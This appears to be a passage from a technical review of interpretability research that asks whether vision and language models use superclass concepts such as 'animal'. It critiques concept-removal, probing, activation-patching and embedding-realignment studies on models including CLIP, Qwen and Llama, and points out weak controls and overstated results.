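*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) removed the ten most influential concepts from CLIP's representation of each of 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The predicted class changed for 16.9% of the pictures, compared with 1.4% when ten random concepts were removed. This shows that CLIP's predictions depend on some of the concepts the method finds. But the control matched the number of concepts, not the size of the component removed, and concepts chosen for their influence should have more effect than random ones. The paper also counted all changed predictions equally, whether from one terrier to another or from a terrier to a truck.

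*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) tests whether removing misleading concepts from CLIP's image embeddings improves accuracy. The researchers split the embeddings into 50 concepts, identified those that seemed to represent the background or another irrelevant feature, and rebuilt the embeddings without them. Accuracy rose from 6.23% to 18.8% on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The researchers also rebuilt the embeddings from all 50 concepts, which separates the effect of removing concepts from the effect of rebuilding. The same procedure could remove a component shared by all animals, but they did not try this.

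Researchers can also edit a concept with a sparse autoencoder, by turning down one feature and rebuilding the embedding. Grandien and colleagues argue that a hierarchy of features would make editing easier, since users otherwise have to find and change many related features separately. But absorption could make this test fail. If the bird feature is already inactive for a picture of a chicken, turning it off changes nothing, and a researcher might conclude that the network doesn't use *bird* even though the chicken feature still contains that information. The edit should therefore also cover the narrower features, or remove the bird direction from the whole embedding.

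In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) swapped concepts inside Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that gives text answers to questions about pictures. They showed it a national flag and asked for either the country or its capital. To change Canada into Australia, they took the directions in the model's internal state associated with words for the two countries. They replaced the state's component along those directions with the component from a run on the Australian flag, and left the rest unchanged. If the model then gives Canberra as the capital instead of Ottawa, the information about the country must have influenced the later computation.

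When the question was about the country, swapping only the directions of the two names redirected nearly every answer. Questions about the capital required swapping more directions. Swapping about eight directions per country, based on different forms of its name, changed fewer than half of the answers to the new capital. Swapping only five, chosen because they best reconstructed the model's state, changed nearly all of them. Huang and Wang excluded the names of the capitals from these directions, so the swap did not simply insert the answer.

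This matters for superclasses because removing only the direction of the word "animal" might leave most of what the model represents about animals in place. Huang and Wang also point out that the name of a broader category, such as "transport" for a bicycle, can express part of a concept. Swapping cat for truck could therefore change both the subclass and the superclass, and the test wouldn't show which change affected the answer. A more specific test would show the model a cat, replace only the component for *mammal* with the one for *bird*, and ask whether the animal lays eggs.

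They also propose two tests, one for whether a component is necessary and one for whether it is sufficient. The first replaces the component with its counterpart from a run on a plain grey image and checks whether the model stops giving the right answer. The second inserts the component from the real picture into the grey run and checks whether the model gives the right answer again. Both tests would work for a superclass, provided that answering the question requires that superclass.

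### Readable at one depth, used at another

A layer of a network can contain readable information that no longer affects the network's answer. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) shows this for four models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, on visual tasks such as identifying a partly hidden shape. The researchers replaced the model's internal state for one picture with its state for a donor picture that had a different correct answer, or, as a control, the same one. In the early and middle layers, donors with a different answer shifted the model towards that answer more often than the controls did. At the last layer tested, this happened less consistently, although some of the answers were still readable there. By then, the model may already have passed the information on to another part of its state.

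Same-label donors are also a good control for superclasses. To test whether the network uses *animal* when it processes a picture of a cat, the researcher could compare a donor picture of a dog with one of a truck. The dog should change the subclass but keep the superclass, while the truck should change both.

The right answer may also be readable in the middle layers when the model gives a wrong one. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested two Qwen models on pictures in which the number of some feature differed from the familiar one. When the models gave the familiar number instead of the one in the picture, a trained probe confidently read the correct number from an intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases for the smaller model and 62.5% for the larger one. Later layers increasingly favoured the familiar number. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports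 a similar result for diagrams, whose details remained readable from the image encoder into the language model even though the answers were wrong.

Such a model may not be able to use the answer that can be read from its internal states. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) tested this by inserting the readable answer elsewhere in the computation. Changing a whole layer in this way had no causal effect on the model's output in any of the three models tested. The only effective component the researchers found was a single attention head in InternVL3, which did not itself contain the readable answer. They limit their conclusion to standard ways of replacing internal states and accept that a finer method might still find an effect.

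Failing to read a concept is not good evidence that it is absent either. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) found that, towards the end of the image encoders of two models, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, linear probes became worse at identifying objects. The same information was readable again after the part that connects the encoder to the language model, so it must have been in the encoder all along, in a form that a linear probe could not read. A tree built from the encoder's final vectors might therefore miss a superclass that the full model can still use.

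Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how the effect of a visual cue changes with depth in image classifiers. They ran the same classifier on a picture with the cue and on a copy without it. At each layer, they replaced the part of the first run's state at the cue's location with the corresponding part of the second. If s is the class score with the cue, s₀ the score without it and sₗ the score after the replacement at layer l, they define

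withdrawability = (s − sₗ) / (s − s₀).

Suppose a picture of a waterbird scores 8 for *waterbird* with water in the background and 5 without it. If replacing the background at an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, the withdrawability is 0.9, so the replacement removes most of the water's effect. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the score to 7.7, the withdrawability is 0.1.

Wang and Lu found that the cue's effect spread beyond its original location and later became hard to remove by editing that location. So a late edit can fail even though the prediction still depends on the cue. The same could happen with a superclass if a researcher edits only the part of the state that corresponds to the animal's outline. To rule out reliance on the superclass, the researcher would have to try edits at every layer and in more than one location.

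### Hierarchies in language models

Researchers have tested superclasses more directly in text-only language models. Some of this work begins with the geometry of the representations. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), a feature such as "is an animal" is a vector, and concepts at different levels of a hierarchy are at right angles in a precise sense. The four-class example has this structure, because the animals share (2, 0, 0) and a cat differs from the average animal by the perpendicular vector (0, 1, 0). Moving a picture's representation along (2, 0, 0) changes the choice between animals and vehicles but not between cat and dog.

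When a category has several alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, their vectors form the corners of a simplex, the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron. Park and colleagues tested their predictions on Google's Gemma model using 957 WordNet concepts, and the final version of the paper adds results for Meta's LLaMA-3.

Right angles are weak evidence of a hierarchy, however. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same right angles and shapes appear practically everywhere, including places where they should not. A short calculation shows how easily this can happen. Take any two vectors a and b of equal length, and let m be their average. Then

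m · (a − m) = (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²) / 4 = 0.

So the average is perpendicular to the difference between either vector and the average, whether the classes are cat and dog or cat and truck. Park and colleagues don't use plain averages, so this calculation doesn't refute their result, but it shows why they need meaningless groups as a control.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) accepts that the geometry is real but explains it more simply. Words in the same part of WordNet tend to occur near the same other words. From these statistics, the researchers predicted that the main directions of variation in word vectors would separate broad groups first and narrower ones later. They found this pattern both in word2vec, an older method for making word vectors, and in large language models. On this account, the right angles are approximate and follow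 from how often pairs of words occur together. The geometry could therefore arise even if a model doesn't rely on superclasses for a particular task.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested reading and use side by side. They estimated a vector for each parent concept, such as *baseball player* or *soccer player*, in five domains. To measure how readable a parent was, they checked whether the vector closest to a child concept belonged to the correct parent. To measure its effect, they subtracted the original parent's vector from the child's internal state and added another's:

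h ← h + β ‖h‖ (v_new − v_old),

where h is the state and β sets the strength of the change. They made this change at every layer and counted it as a success if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. The change made Llama 3.1 8B call the baseball player Hank Aaron a soccer player, but it failed to turn LeBron James into a tennis player.

The table compares their method with a simpler one that represents each parent by the average of its children. Scores are for Llama 3.1 8B, and 1 is perfect.

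| Domain | Readable, their method | Effective, their method | Readable, averages | Effective, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

The low scores for averages matter for extracted trees because each parent in those trees is an average of the vectors below it. An average may be good enough for sorting pictures but too crude for an intervention, in which case a failed edit would be weak evidence that the network ignores the superclass. The low scores also suggest that the better method did not succeed just because the model changes its answer after any disturbance. Random vectors of the same length would have tested this more directly, but the main comparison did not include them.

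Qwen3 14B is the clearest example of a model in which the parent could often be read but the edit rarely worked. On a set of organisms that all four models in the study had classified correctly, an observer could read the right parent in 80% of cases, but the edit worked in only 12%. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%. Sakata and colleagues chose each model's settings partly by how well the edits worked, so poor settings are not an obvious explanation for the difference.

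These results are good evidence that a parent's vector can influence the answer when the question asks for the parent, but they don't show that the model uses the parent as an intermediate step when it chooses between the parent's children. An image classifier with only cat, dog, car and truck as labels never outputs a superclass, so the equivalent test would have to measure changes in which of those four labels it outputs.

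### Rearranging the space to fit a chosen tree

Schwalbe and colleagues also changed the representation, but to correct the extracted tree. They trained a small network to move the embeddings so that clustering would produce a tree closer to a target tree. They did not change the vision-language model itself.

They began by setting a target distance for every pair of training pictures. If x and x′ are pictures of classes C and C′, the target is

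2 d(x, x′) + t(C, C′) / Z − 2 d(C, C′),

where d is the cosine distance, between two embeddings in the first term and between the average vectors of the two classes in the last. The number of steps between the classes in the target tree is t, and Z brings these steps to the same scale as the distances. The first term keeps the variation among pictures, the last removes most of the original distance between classes, and the middle one puts in the distance from the tree. For example, if a cat picture and a truck picture are 0.6 apart, their class averages are 0.5 apart, the tree has five steps between the classes and Z is 10, the target is 1.2 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.7.

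Next, they used UMAP to find positions that fit these targets. UMAP is usually used to plot high-dimensional data in two dimensions while keeping neighbours together. Here it started from the original embeddings and moved them within the same space. This gave new positions only for the training pictures, so the researchers trained a network with two hidden layers to reproduce the moves for any embedding.

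In the main test, they swapped two random leaves of the CIFAR-10 tree and used the result as the target. They trained on 2,500 pictures and tested on 10,000, running each of ten swaps three times. They measured success by comparing the distances between classes in the extracted and target trees. The table gives the share of the original mismatch that remained, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no progress. It also gives zero-shot accuracy before and after the change, using either each class's average picture (its midpoint) or its text vector.

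| Model | Mismatch left | Midpoints, before | Midpoints, after | Text, before | Text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 0.589 | 0.804 | 0.701 | 0.753 | 0.579 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 0.850 | 0.958 | 0.858 | 0.946 | 0.732 |
| FLAVA | 0.731 | 0.923 | 0.786 | 0.890 | 0.688 |
| SigLIP at 224 pixels | 0.720 | 0.931 | 0.837 | 0.914 | 0.723 |

Schwalbe and colleagues write that the method can fully align CLIP with a tree in which automobile and frog have swapped places. That may be true of this swap, but on average 85% of the mismatch remained for CLIP. The results varied widely, with a variance of 0.28. Values between 0 and 1 with that average could not have a variance above 0.13, so some runs must have ended further from the target than they started.

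The edit distance between the trees supports the same conclusion. A perfect match would have a distance of 0, but the average for CLIP was 0.098, with a variance of only 0.0007. If that variance covers all 30 runs, at most two can have matched the target exactly. These averages may also make the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose its settings on the same leaf-swapping task.

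They describe the loss of accuracy as moderate, but with midpoints, CLIP's error rate more than tripled, from 4.2% to 14.2%. With text vectors, the usual way of using CLIP, it rose from 5.4% to 26.8%, so a user who wants a more plausible tree would have to accept about one extra mistake in every five pictures.

Other targets gave mixed results. When the researchers moved the image embeddings towards the tree from the text encoder, 13% of the mismatch remained for FLAVA, but SigLIP ended up slightly further from the target than before. For trees from the SUMO ontology, 71% to 89% of the mismatch remained. The two-layer network usually came closer to the target than a linear transformation did. The exception on the leaf swaps was SigLIP, for which the linear transformation left 55% of the mismatch and the two-layer network left 72%.

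The experiment shows that the space can be partly rearranged, but not that the original model relied on the old tree. The small network comes after CLIP's encoder, so it can learn groupings that CLIP never used. For example, it can move frogs towards vehicles, but that wouldn't suggest that CLIP had treated frogs as vehicles. Moving them back would be equally weak evidence that CLIP had relied on *animal*.

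The loss of accuracy also doesn't show that the network relies on the superclasses, because training a network on only 2,500 pictures might make the classes harder for it to tell apart whatever the target is. The researchers could test this by running the same procedure with the original tree as the target. If accuracy fell just as much, the procedure would explain the loss. If it fell much less, the swap would account for the difference, and the researchers could then check whether the extra mistakes were between frogs and vehicles.
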